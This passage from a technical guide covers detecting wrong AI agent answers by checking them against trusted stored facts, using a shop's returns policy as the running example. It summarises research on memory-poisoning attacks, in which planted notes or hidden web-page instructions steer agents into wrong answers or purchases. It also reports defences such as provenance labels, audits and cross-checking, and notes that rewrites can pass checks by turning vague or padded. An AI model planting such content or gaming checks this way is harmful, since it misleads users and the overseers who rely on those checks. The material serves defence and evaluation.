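MemSecBench covers attacks on agents' own memories more broadly. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In each case, the agent met malicious content during an ordinary task and later received a harmless request related to that content. On average, the content remained in memory in 84.2 percent of cases, the agent retrieved it in 76.1 percent and acted on it in 53.7 percent, and the attack fully succeeded in 50.3 percent.

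The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to follow what it had retrieved, so the stores filtered out little. No memory system was safest in every combination. With GPT-5.5, the success rate ranged from 41 to 61 percent depending on the other software. Every case starts with the agent already exposed to the malicious content, so these figures don't show how often real attackers get that far. They also apply to stores that the agent can write to, and a returns policy doesn't have to be kept in one.

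### Restricting who can write

A shop can prevent many of these problems by keeping its anchors in a file that only the responsible manager can edit. The agent may suggest changes, and staff may upload documents for it to read, but the detector uses neither as an anchor until the manager approves it.

This is harder to enforce when software has to judge who said what. Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting every permission record that cited anyone without the authority to grant it. Across the cases they tested, the share of unauthorised requests that the executors carried out fell from 23.5 to 7.3 percent. But the share of legitimate requests carried out also fell, from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, because the filter deleted valid permissions whose records cited a colleague as well as the manager. Some false permissions also survived, because a record can cite the right manager but give the wrong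 amount or end date.

Strict rules for writing to memory can also preserve old errors. When the researchers instructed the writers to record only permissions that an authorised person had granted, unauthorised actions fell from 26.6 to 8.5 percent in purchasing and from 45.9 to 11.8 percent in finance, but rose from 10.5 to 20.4 percent in cybersecurity. With the instruction, the writers produced more updates that the system couldn't save, so more withdrawn permissions stayed in memory.

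The earlier advice to leave doubtful facts out of the store needs qualifying when the doubtful fact is an update. If the store has nothing else on the subject, leaving a fact out produces "no verdict". But if the store has an older version, rejecting the update keeps that version in use. A safer design would suspend the older version until someone has decided about the new one.

Periodically rebuilding the memory from the full history worked better. It reduced the average rate of unauthorised actions from 27.7 to 4.3 percent and slightly increased legitimate actions, though the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit could disappear quickly. In one test, the rate was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

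### Labels that only a confirmation can raise

If a store has to hold both trusted and untrusted material, each item needs a label that shows where it came from and stays with it. Ahad and colleagues tested an earlier system that kept such labels only during a session, and it lost them in 101 of 110 cases when a later session retrieved the document. They instead saved the label "external" with each uploaded document and removed certain instructions from such documents before an agent read them. This blocked the attack in 107 of the 110 cases. But if an agent summarised an external document, the system could store the summary as internal.

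*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which a summary of untrusted material remains untrusted. Nothing can change the label on a stored item. Untrusted content becomes trusted only when the system displays the exact text with its source and a person or an automated verifier accepts it. The system then makes a new, trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged.

For example, a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister. The number is on a web page that the agent saved earlier, where an attacker has also hidden an instruction. The main agent can't read the saved page. A separate model with no access to tools searches the page and returns only a reference to what it found. Before the email goes out, the system shows the user the exact text it would send, so she can accept the phone number or refuse if the text is the attacker's instruction.

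Jiang and colleagues proved that, if the software follows these rules, every value the agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as email, is one that the user typed or confirmed for that tool. They checked the proof in Lean. On a benchmark of delayed memory attacks, no attack succeeded against the system with any of three language-model verifiers, across four main models. When the system accepted every request automatically, attacks succeeded in up to 10 percent of cases.

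The guarantee covers where a value came from and who approved it. In the paper's words, trust means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". A wrong phone number becomes trusted if the user confirms it. Approval also isn't tied to a time or a task, so the dentist's old number stays trusted after the dentist moves. A shop that used these labels would know that a manager had approved the 30-day rule, but not whether the rule still applied.

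### Expiry dates

Each anchor gets an expiry date so that the detector doesn't rely on outdated facts. If no one has confirmed the anchor again by that date, the detector returns "no verdict" instead of using it.

The right interval depends on how often facts change and how good the agent is. Suppose each fact has a small probability λ per month of becoming false without anyone noticing, and someone checks every fact every T months and corrects the false ones. Just after a check, no anchors are wrong. Just before the next one, a share of about λT are. On average, therefore,

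a ≈ λT ÷ 2.

To keep the answer the likelier culprit in a disagreement, the shop needs a to be smaller than e, which means

T < 2e ÷ λ.

The more accurate the agent is, the more often the shop needs to check its stored facts. If 2 percent of facts go out of date each month, a check every five months is just enough for an agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time. The shop needs monthly checks if the agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, and checks every two weeks if it is wrong 0.5 percent of the time.

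Expiry has a drawback, because most expired anchors will still be true and coverage falls until someone confirms them. A fact can also change the day after a check, before its anchor expires. A shop can reduce the work of rechecking by setting different intervals for different facts, since shipping charges probably change more often than the rule that refunds go to the original card. When a fact has a known end date, storing that date with the fact is more useful than estimating one.

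### Dependency links

Some changes make a fact false long before its expiry date. To catch these, the store can record what each fact depends on, as Wang and colleagues' system Tether does. When the agent records that grouse has passed, Tether also records that this result depends on the model and, through it, on the key. Before the agent next reads the record, Tether checks these dependencies. If any has failed or has a newer version, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

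With Tether, the agent published 0.3 percent of the items whose failure was elsewhere, compared with 62 percent without the links. It needed 2.54 checks per request, while an agent that checked everything needed 4.05. A simpler method, which discards every earlier pass whenever anything fails, was equally safe for these items but needed 32 percent more checks than Tether.

These results depend on the links being present. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. The agent published 9.4 percent of the failing items when the dependency came up in an earlier session, and 22.1 percent when it came up in a later one. Almost all of these errors involved missing links. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing items with a missing link, but only 1 of the 370 with a complete chain.

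The system must also recognise that something has failed. The researchers replayed 24 real security advisories about software written in the Go language. When a simulated user mentioned an advisory only in passing, and the advisory gave a range of affected versions, the agent then published two thirds of those versions, with or without Tether.

A store doesn't need to record every dependency to find most of the conclusions that a correction makes wrong. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, had a language model link each stored conclusion only to the facts that supported it. For longer chains of reasoning, these links covered about half of the true dependencies, but following them still found 95 to 100 percent of the conclusions that a correction had made wrong. Following the same number of equally accurate random links found only about two thirds.

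Some facts can change without affecting the conclusion. Suppose a shop offers free return shipping if an item is faulty or the customer is a member. For a member whose headphones work, the conclusion "free" depends only on her membership. If the shop later finds that the headphones are faulty, the conclusion still holds. If it finds that her membership has lapsed, the system can follow the link from her membership to the conclusion and work it out again from all the facts. Links to some of the facts are enough if those facts guarantee the conclusion by themselves.

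After a source fact is corrected, agents can still answer wrongly if the old conclusion stays in the store. In another test by Chae and colleagues, agents answered 90.7 percent of questions correctly when the source fact had been corrected but the conclusion hadn't, and 99.6 percent when the researchers removed the conclusion. In all of these tests, the corrections came from outside. Links can show which anchors a change affects only after someone has reported the change.

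### A second independent source

An operator can discover an unreported error by comparing the anchor with a second source. Suppose each source is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the agent is wrong 0.5 percent of the time. With one source, a disagreement is twice as likely to come from the anchor as from the answer. If both sources agree with each other and contradict the answer, the odds that the answer is wrong become at least

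0.005 × 0.99² to 0.01² × 0.995,

or about 49 to 1. This is a minimum because two sources that are both wrong may also contradict each other.

The improvement depends heavily on the second source being independent of the first. If it is a copy, the odds remain 1 to 2. If it shares half of the first source's errors, the odds improve only to about even.

A second source can also expose errors the agent has copied. In the earlier example, 80 of the 4,000 covered answers relied on wrong anchors, and the detector raised no alarms. If an independent second source is wrong 1 percent of the time, comparing the two sources will reveal at least 79 of those 80 errors, along with about 39 cases where the second source is wrong. The shop can make this comparison before any customer asks a question.

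A second model that reads the same material does not provide independent evidence. Cerruti and colleagues had models write eight versions of each memory and choose the best. At least one version was completely correct in 54.2 percent of cases, but the models chose a correct one in only 23.8 percent. When a different model made the choice, the figure was only slightly higher, at 25.0 percent.

PerMIT has a similar limitation when people share memories. An item becomes trusted for everyone once enough users or their agents approve it. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, requiring more approvals made a malicious item less likely to become trusted, but only up to a point. The risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, so the researchers recommend reviewers that rely on different models.

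Some facts have only one authoritative source. For example, a shop's manager decides its returns policy, and the website, receipts and payment system can only repeat it. If they differ, at least one is out of date, but the shop has to ask the manager which. If they all repeat the same old policy, comparing them won't show that it has changed.

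## What to do when an answer contradicts a trusted fact

Suppose the shop's agent writes, "You can return your opened headphones within 30 days," and the detector raises an alarm because the policy file allows 14 days for opened electronics. The shop has to decide whether to send the reply, what to send instead, and whether the reply or the policy file is wrong. The customer is waiting for the first two decisions, while the third may take a manager a day. The shop may be right to hold back the reply even if the manager later finds the file was out of date.

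### The cost of each response

Amazon's checking service reports what it finds and never blocks an answer itself, according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, so its users decide what to do when an answer contradicts a trusted fact. An operator has five main options.

The costs in the table are invented. They assume that a wrong answer costs the shop $20, leaving a customer without an answer costs $6, and a staff review costs $4. They also assume that reviewers always find the right answer, and that rewriting corrects every wrong answer but spoils every correct one. The two checks come from the 10,000-answer example, where 24 percent of the text checker's alarms and 91 percent of the exact check's alarms were justified.

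| Response | If the answer was correct | If the answer was wrong | Cost per alarm, text checker | Cost per alarm, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and send the answer | No harm | The customer is misled | $4.80 | $18.20 |
| Block the answer | She gets no answer | She gets no answer | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Send it to a person | Delay and staff time | Delay and staff time | $4.00 | $4.00 |
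| Rewrite it to match the anchor | It may become wrong | It usually becomes right | $15.20 | $1.80 |
| Ask the customer | She answers a needless question | Helps if she has the missing fact | Varies | Varies |

Rewriting is the cheapest response to the exact check's alarms but the most expensive response to the text checker's. Its cost also depends heavily on whether the anchors are correct. If 1 percent of the exact check's comparisons use a wrong anchor, the check's precision falls to 77 percent, as calculated in the previous section. Rewriting then costs $4.60 per alarm, more than a staff review.

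None of these responses helps with a wrong answer that raises no alarm. A more sensitive detector would catch more of these answers, but it would also raise more false alarms. An operator who only logs alarms can tolerate this more easily than one who blocks answers, because each false alarm does less harm.

Asking the customer makes sense when she knows something the shop doesn't, such as whether she has opened the box. A written rule for when to ask is safer than letting a language model decide. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) tested whether models keep a remembered fact, verify it or ask the user. One Qwen model chose to ask in only 1 of the 12 cases that called for it.

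### Why a contradiction does not supply the correction

The agent's sentence about the headphones contradicts the policy because it pairs "opened" with "30 days". Changing either would remove the contradiction. The number is wrong if the box is open, and "opened" is wrong if the box is sealed.

Database researchers ran into this problem when they tried to repair records automatically. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a British supplier's record lists the area code 020 and the city Edinburgh. Since 020 is London's code, at least one of the two is wrong, but the rule linking codes to cities can't show which. A program that makes the smallest change needed for consistency might replace Edinburgh with London. Here the city was right, so the program would overwrite it and keep the wrong area code.

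Their solution, a "certain fix", needs master data the company trusts, editing rules for copying values from it, and at least one field a person has confirmed. For example, the postcode rule mentioned earlier copies values from the matching master record only if someone has confirmed the postcode.

| Field | As entered | Master record | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode (confirmed) | EH7 4AH | EH7 4AH | EH7 4AH |
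| Area code | 020 | 131 | 131 |
| Street | 501 Elm St. | 51 Elm Row | 51 Elm Row |
| City | Edinburgh | Edinburgh | Edinburgh |

A fix is certain only if every way of applying the rules gives the same result and the confirmed fields are enough to establish all the others. Another record in the example has the same postcode, but its area code and home telephone number match those of a different person in London. The postcode rule would give it the Edinburgh address, and a second rule, based on the telephone number, would give it the London one. Someone has to confirm which field is right before the program changes anything. In tests on hospital and publication records, most records needed two or three rounds of confirmation.

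For the headphones, the policy file is the master data. If the customer has said she opened the box, that is the confirmed field, and the rule for opened electronics gives the correct number, 14. If she hasn't said whether she opened it, the shop has a contradiction but no certain fix.

A program can correct an answer without confirmation when the wrong value shows what the mistake was. In *Dependable Data Repairing with Fixing Rules*, Wang and Tang (2017) list known wrong values with their corrections. If a travel record gives China as the country and Shanghai as its capital, their rule changes the capital to Beijing, because people may mistake a country's largest city for its capital. If the record gives China and Tokyo, the rule changes nothing, because the country could equally be wrong. A shop could do the same with an old returns period. If its policy used to allow 60 days, an agent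 that writes "60 days" has probably used the old version, and the detector can safely suggest the new one.

### Returning the violated rule to the model

Many operators will prefer to have the agent correct its own reply. In the loop AWS describes, the application sends the model its original answer, the facts and claims the checker extracted, and the rules the answer violated. The model rewrites the answer and the service checks it again. AWS recommends stopping after two to five rounds, then sending either the best version with a warning or a standard message.

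*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measures how much the feedback helps. Its checks recompute an agent's totals from the data it received and test whether it made every required lookup. When an agent failed a check, Dubey returned it to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. An independent grader then decided whether the new answer was right, so an agent couldn't succeed just by passing the check.

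Having the agent simply try again recovered 16 percent of the 55 runs with wrong answers. Telling it which check it had failed recovered 45 percent. Adding the values that the check had found recovered 36 percent, although nearly half of those messages contained the correct total. After Dubey adjusted for the number of methods tested, telling the agent only which check it had failed was the one method clearly better than a simple retry. That method raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52 to 73 percent.

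This repair broke no correct answers because the checks hadn't flagged any. An operator using a text checker can't expect the same, because most of its alarms flag correct answers. Retrying also failed when a tool was broken, because the agent got the same bad result again. A shop would have this problem if its agent kept reading last year's policy.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) found that passages of evidence worked better as feedback than lists of false claims to avoid, because models often misunderstood instructions to leave out particular details. For the headphones, this suggests sending the agent the 14-day rule instead of telling it not to write "30 days".

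### Answers that pass without being right

A loop that stops at the first answer to pass the check will sometimes stop at a wrong one. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, τ the probability that a correct attempt passes, and φ the probability that a wrong one passes. If the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by τ/φ:

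odds after passing = p/(1 − p) × τ/φ.

p varies between questions, and the questions that need many attempts are mostly the ones the agent gets wrong. An answer that passed on the fifth attempt is therefore less reliable than one that passed on the first. The two would be equally reliable if p were the same for every question.

Suppose a shop's agent receives 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It answers the easy ones correctly 90 percent of the time and the hard ones 10 percent of the time. The check passes every correct answer and 30 percent of wrong ones, and each retry is independent.

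| Attempt | Answers that pass | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 874 | 54 | 6% |
| Second | 82 | 19 | 23% |
| Third | 19 | 11 | 58% |

By the third attempt, most answers that pass are wrong, even though the check is as good as it was on the first.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this effect in solutions to math problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before one passed an automatic check, then had experts grade samples of the passing solutions. The experts judged 28 percent of the sampled solutions wrong where two attempts were enough, 35 percent where the model needed three or four, and 49 percent where it needed five to eight. Two language-model judges showed the same trend but flagged far fewer errors, at most 24 percent in the last group. An operator who relied on such a judge to monitor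 the loop would therefore underestimate the error rate.

More retries can make results worse. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a research agent that tries again when its findings fail a check. With at most one retry, 128 of its 773 findings still carried a warning, and it answered 67.3 percent of 150 questions correctly. With a limit of five, only 2 findings carried a warning and accuracy was 73.3 percent. A limit of ten removed the last warnings, but accuracy fell to 66.0 percent. The drop was 11 questions, so chance may explain some of it, but having no warnings left didn't mean that the answers had improved.

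The right number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. When they assigned a penalty to programs that passed only the standard tests, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even if computing was free. If the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best choice for a weak model could be to make no attempts.

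A rewrite can also pass by becoming too vague to contradict anything. Most evidence for this comes from training, where developers reward a model for passing factual checks. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that rewarding only the share of statements that are true favours short answers with little detail. When the reward also counts the number of true statements, models can add irrelevant ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one such reward led a model to pad its answers with general facts, and they beat the original model's answers in only 36.9 percent of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4 percent. The effect is probably weaker in a loop of five rewrites, because training involves far more attempts.

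A shop can guard against vague rewrites by requiring each rewrite to state the returns period and agree with the rule that the first version broke, rather than accepting any rewrite that no longer contradicts the policy. AWS's loop requires a VALID result, but this covers only the claims that the service translated. AWS also recommends sending answers that contain nothing the policy covers, so a vague enough rewrite could still reach the customer.

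The loop should also preserve the correct parts of the first answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests of rewriting measure how much supported content remains. If the agent's first reply correctly said that the refund would go to the customer's card, a rewrite that fixes the deadline but omits where the refund will go is only a partial success.

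### Tracing a wrong answer to a stored record

Correcting one reply doesn't prevent the next customer from getting the same wrong answer. If the agent learned "30 days" from a note in its memory, someone has to find the note. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with two scores.

The first score comes from replaying the failure without each retrieved note in turn, much as Ahad and colleagues did with planted documents. If h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the influence of note m is

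influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m).

The second score is a small text classifier's estimate of how strongly a note contradicts other notes on similar subjects. MemAudit combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.6 on the first, and deletes the notes with the highest totals.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two attacks that plant false notes through ordinary conversation. In one, the notes made the agent give the wrong letter in multiple-choice questions that mentioned food. In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when asked for a toothbrush. With GPT-4o as the agent, MemAudit cut the success rate of the first attack from 70 percent to zero, and of the second from 83.3 percent to zero. Deleting the same number of notes at random didn't help. Using either score alone left 32 to 48 percent of attacks succeeding, and combining them with a weight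 of 0.4 or 0.8 left 29 to 36 percent. The operator of a live system wouldn't know in advance which weight was best.

The method stopped working reliably when false notes became common. In the multiple-choice test, it stopped every attack when 20 percent of the notes were false, but when 25 percent were false, 60 percent of attacks succeeded. If two notes both contain "30 days", removing either one leaves the other, so the replay identifies neither as the cause of the wrong answer. The false notes also agree with one another, which lowers their contradiction scores. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of a memory in this state.

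MemAudit starts from a failure that someone has noticed, and in these tests a program identified exactly which outputs counted as harmful. If a shop used alarms as its signal instead, the audit would miss any error the detector missed. For example, if the agent and the detector relied on the same false policy, there would be no alarm and nothing to replay. A false alarm could do more damage. Suppose the shop has extended its returns period and the agent has a correct note about the change, but the policy file is out of date. The replay would show that the "failure" disappears without the note, and the audit could delete the only correct record. The shop should therefore confirm that an answer was wrong before it searches for the cause.

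### Comparing memories with one another

A system can also look for bad notes before the agent uses them. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent retrieve several related notes and reason from each one separately. If one note leads to a conclusion unlike the others, the system discards it and saves the faulty reasoning in a separate store of lessons. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake.

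The cut of more than 95 percent in attack success that the researchers report applies to an early stage of the attack. In tests on health records, the success rate at the retrieval stage fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent or less. The rate at which attacks changed the final result fell from 100 percent to between 6 and 36 percent, depending on the models. Retrieving more notes helped. In one setup, going from two notes to eight reduced successful attacks from 42 to 4 percent. The defense's effect on accuracy in ordinary health-record tasks ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12. In a separate test in *MAFIA* (2026), A-MemGuard flagged 72 to 81 percent of the planted notes that the agent retrieved, but also 41 to 48 percent of the harmless ones.

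The method assumes that most retrieved notes are correct. If three of four notes repeat an old returns policy, the system discards the correct one as an outlier and may save it as a mistake to avoid. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can cause the same problem by planting many similar notes.

Sometimes false notes don't need a majority. *SMSR* (2026) describes a defence that runs the agent repeatedly with different notes removed and takes the most common answer. The false answers all used nearly the same words, while the honest ones said "I don't know" in many different ways. As a result, 93.3 percent of attacks succeeded when the vote counted matching wording, compared with 13.3 percent when it grouped the same answers by meaning.

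Comparing each note with the policy file avoids this problem, because three copies of an old policy contradict the file as clearly as one does. Comparing notes with one another is more useful when the shop has no trusted fact to check them against. That comparison needs at least two notes, so when there is only one, a version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check but does not treat the note as safe.

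### When to doubt the anchor

A contradiction is also evidence against the anchor, though usually weak evidence. Suppose the anchor is wrong 1 percent of the time and a less trusted source, such as the agent or a customer, is wrong 5 percent of the time. When the two disagree, the odds from the previous section give about a 16 percent chance that the anchor is wrong. Automatically replacing the anchor would overwrite a true fact about five times in six, and it would let anyone change the shop's policy by contradicting it once. But 16 percent is far more than the usual 1 percent, so a person should check the anchor.

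A second contradiction can reverse the odds if it comes from an independent source. Suppose two such sources, each wrong 5 percent of the time, agree with each other and contradict the anchor. The odds that the anchor is wrong are then at least

0.01 × 0.95² to 0.99 × 0.05²,

or about 3.6 to 1. This calculation doesn't apply when the same agent contradicts the anchor in 20 conversations, since it may have made one mistake 20 times. Better evidence would be that staff keep accepting returns on day 40, or that reviewers keep deciding that the agent was right. A sudden rise in alarms from one rule is also worth investigating. If the shop hasn't changed the agent or its instructions, the rule may have gone out of date.

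KATARA, a data-cleaning system described by Wang and Tang, compares tables with a large store of facts. When a record doesn't match, either the record is wrong or the store is incomplete, and KATARA asks people to decide which. Wang and Tang also cite methods that treat both the data and the rules as open to correction. MemGuard, the memory system by Wang and colleagues in which a model inspects each lesson, keeps a confidence score and links to conflicting notes with each record. It uses these to make doubtful notes less likely to influence the agent, and eventually to retire them. This suits an agent's own notes, but a returns policy doesn't become less valid each time somebody disputes it. If the manager confirms that the 14-day rule still applies, earlier disagreements no longer count against it.

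While an anchor is under review, the shop can keep using it to flag conflicting answers but stop rewriting them to match it. Staff can handle the affected replies until the manager decides. But a conflicting update from the manager herself is reason enough to suspend the old rule.

If the anchor turns out to be wrong, the shop also has to find the answers it has already affected. AWS recommends logging each check with its result, the action taken, every rewrite and the policy version. The shop can then use the log to find customers whose correct answers it rewrote using the old rule, and customers who received wrong answers that the detector had marked "agrees".

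## Measuring the detector without an answer key

In the 10,000-answer example, the agent gave 500 wrong answers and the text checker raised 552 alarms. The totals are close by coincidence, because the checker's 418 false alarms nearly offset the 366 errors it missed. An operator who saw only the alarms might conclude that about 5.5 percent of the answers were wrong, which is close to the true 5 percent. The exact check raised only 209 alarms on the same answers.

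A fall in the alarm rate is just as hard to interpret. For example, very different changes could make the text checker's alarms drop by about a tenth from one month to the next.

| What changed | True alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 134 | 418 | 552 | 500 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 67 | 429 | 496 | 250 |
| New products without rules cut coverage from 40 to 36 percent | 121 | 376 | 497 | 500 |
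| One lookup in ten fails | 121 | 376 | 497 | 500 |

Halving the errors barely reduces the number of alarms, because most alarms were false. Operators could tell the three cases apart using the logs of coverage and failed lookups recommended earlier.

Figures can also change because the detector was revised. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited software that labels what agents did in recorded runs. One of their detectors checks whether an agent used a wrong value from a faulty calculator. When they revised it and ran it again on the same recordings, the number of undecided cases for one model fell from 56 of 155 to 6. An operator should therefore run a new version of the detector on old answers before comparing this month's figures with last month's.

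### Reviewing alarms and silent answers

People have to grade some answers to learn the real error rate. Grading the answers that raised alarms shows how many alarms were justified, but it can't reveal the errors the detector missed. Reviewers also need to grade a random sample of the answers that raised no alarm.

Suppose they grade all 552 alarms and find that 134 are true. They then grade 400 of the 9,448 silent answers and find 15 errors. The estimated number of missed errors is

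9,448 × 15 ÷ 400 ≈ 354,

and the estimated recall is

134 ÷ (134 + 354) ≈ 27 percent.

The sample contained only 15 errors, and another could easily have contained 10 or 20. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of silent answers that are wrong runs from about 2.3 to 6.1 percent, which corresponds to between 216 and 576 missed errors and a recall between 19 and 38 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. If 552 alarms are too many to grade, reviewers can sample those too, though this adds some uncertainty.

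It helps to record whether each silent answer was marked "agrees" or "no verdict". In a proportional sample of 400, about 146 would be "agrees" and 254 "no verdict". If 3 of the errors are in the first group and 12 in the second, the estimates are 71 and 283 missed errors. In that case, the detector covered about 42 percent of the wrong answers and caught 65 percent of those it covered, so the shop would gain more from writing new rules than from improving the comparison. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies tools that fail without an error message, reports coverage and the share of covered faults caught for nine kinds of fault. Its detector caught more than 73 percent of the covered faults of each kind, but its overall recall varied substantially from one kind to another.

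Finding no errors in a sample of silent answers doesn't prove that the rest are correct. If a share p of the silent answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence. If 400 reviews find no errors, up to 0.75 percent of the silent answers could still be wrong, or about 71 of them. If only 30 reviews find no errors, the bound is 10 percent, which is higher than the agent's actual error rate.

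Audits take a lot of work when errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference alongside the papers under review. They found 20 hallucinations by reviewers, or about 1.7 per 100 reviews. At that rate, a sample of 400 reviews would contain about seven.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the results most when wrong answers are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject 1 percent of correct answers, they will add about 91 false errors to the 366 real ones that the text checker missed, and its estimated recall will fall from 27 to 23 percent. Some questions are also hard for people to judge. Adeniji and colleagues asked two people to decide whether agents had genuinely checked their work, without showing them the automatic labels. The two reviewers agreed only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and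 1 is perfect agreement). Hiding the detector's verdict keeps reviewers from repeating it. In an earlier round, the reviewer could see the labels and, for 67 of 90 runs, confirmed all of the run's labels in a single step.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

The detector gives a verdict on every answer, while reviewers grade only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, combines the two to estimate the agent's error rate. It starts with the alarm rate among the ungraded answers and subtracts the amount by which alarms overstate errors in a graded random sample:

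error rate ≈ A − (1/m) Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ).

Here A is the alarm rate among the ungraded answers and m is the number of graded ones. For each graded answer, aᵢ is 1 if it raised an alarm and eᵢ is 1 if it was wrong.

Suppose reviewers grade 400 of the 10,000 answers at random. The text checker flagged 22 of the 400, and reviewers found 20 wrong. The number of alarms therefore exceeds the number of errors by 2 in 400, or 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the alarm rate of 5.5 percent gives an error rate of about 5 percent.

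The 400 graded answers alone give an estimate of 5 percent, so PPI is only worth using if it makes the estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods and gives formulas for their variance. The table applies these formulas to the example and shows the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) in percentage points.

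| Method | With the text checker | With the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers only | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| PPI | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| Tuned PPI | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.1 | 1.6 |

With the text checker, ordinary PPI gives a worse estimate than ignoring the detector, because most of the checker's alarms are false and add noise. Tuned PPI multiplies the detector's contribution by the weight that minimises the variance, here about 0.2. The 9,600 extra verdicts then help only as much as grading about 18 more answers, compared with nearly 190 for the exact check's verdicts.

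The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, uses two measured rates, how often the detector flags wrong answers and how often it flags correct ones. It solves for the error rate that would produce the observed number of alarms, which involves dividing by the difference between the two rates. For the text checker, that difference is only 0.22, so small mistakes in measuring the rates become four or five times larger in the estimated error rate.

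All of these methods need a random sample. If the shop grades only answers that customers complained about, the correction will reflect only those answers.

### Planted errors

An operator can also test the detector with deliberate errors. The operator takes answers that reviewers have confirmed, changes one detail in each, such as "14 days" to "30 days", and runs the detector on the altered versions without sending them to customers. If it flags 190 of 200, it catches about 95 percent of errors like these. The operator can instead change the rule in a test copy of the store, and the detector should then flag every answer that states the old rule. Planting a few errors every hour will also reveal a broken lookup within the hour.

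The changed rule must not reach the agent, or the agent's answers will change too and will no longer conflict with the rule. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines software tests with this problem, in which the expected result changes along with the fault that the test should expose.

Planted errors measure the catch rate, not recall, because whoever plants them alters statements that a stored rule covers. In the example, the exact check would catch 95 percent of planted errors but only 38 percent of the agent's real errors.

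Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural errors on the same subject. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this with 12 language models that reviewed computer code for hardware designs. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other language models had written, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is part of code that a model generated to look right. Similarly, when a shop's agent wrongly applies the 30-day rule to opened headphones, the error is much harder to catch than a planted "47 days" would be, because the policy does contain the number 30.

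Software testers have argued about planted faults for years. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites research that compared how well sets of tests caught planted faults and real ones. After accounting for the number of tests in a set, the researchers found that the share of planted faults it caught was only weakly related to its success with real faults.

A middle course is to make real model errors more likely. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for hallucination detectors, calls these errors "semi-natural". One benchmark, for example, withholds the document that a model needs to answer the question. A shop could remove the returns policy from a test copy of its agent, ask about returns and have someone label the answers. The wrong answers would be the agent's own, but they might differ from the mistakes it makes when it has the policy.

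Someone also has to check that planted errors really are errors. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs from one source, but all of these apparent misses came from three faulty test items.

### Planting faults in the checker

Testers can also plant faults in the checking software. Chen (2026) did this to the grader of tau-bench in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. Like its successor tau2-bench, tau-bench judges each run largely by the final state of the database.

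Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader, including one that passed every run and one that ignored the database, then used eight checks to look for the faults. One check confirms that the grader fails a run in which the agent did nothing, and another confirms that grading a run twice gives the same result. Chen applied the faults to the benchmark's airline and retail tasks and to a small artificial set. In 57 of the 63 combinations of fault and task set, Chen could show that the fault changed the grader's behaviour, and the checks caught 54 of these. They flagged no problems in the repaired grader without planted faults.

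All three misses involved the same fault, a grader that hid its own internal errors. The check for this fault required an observed error and had none, so it recorded the test as "not applicable". An anchor detector can fail in the same way if it returns "no verdict" when its search crashes.

Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the result of 54 out of 57 doesn't measure how often the checks would catch unknown defects. The checks also missed a real weakness in the grader, which accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one, so "140" can pass for "14".

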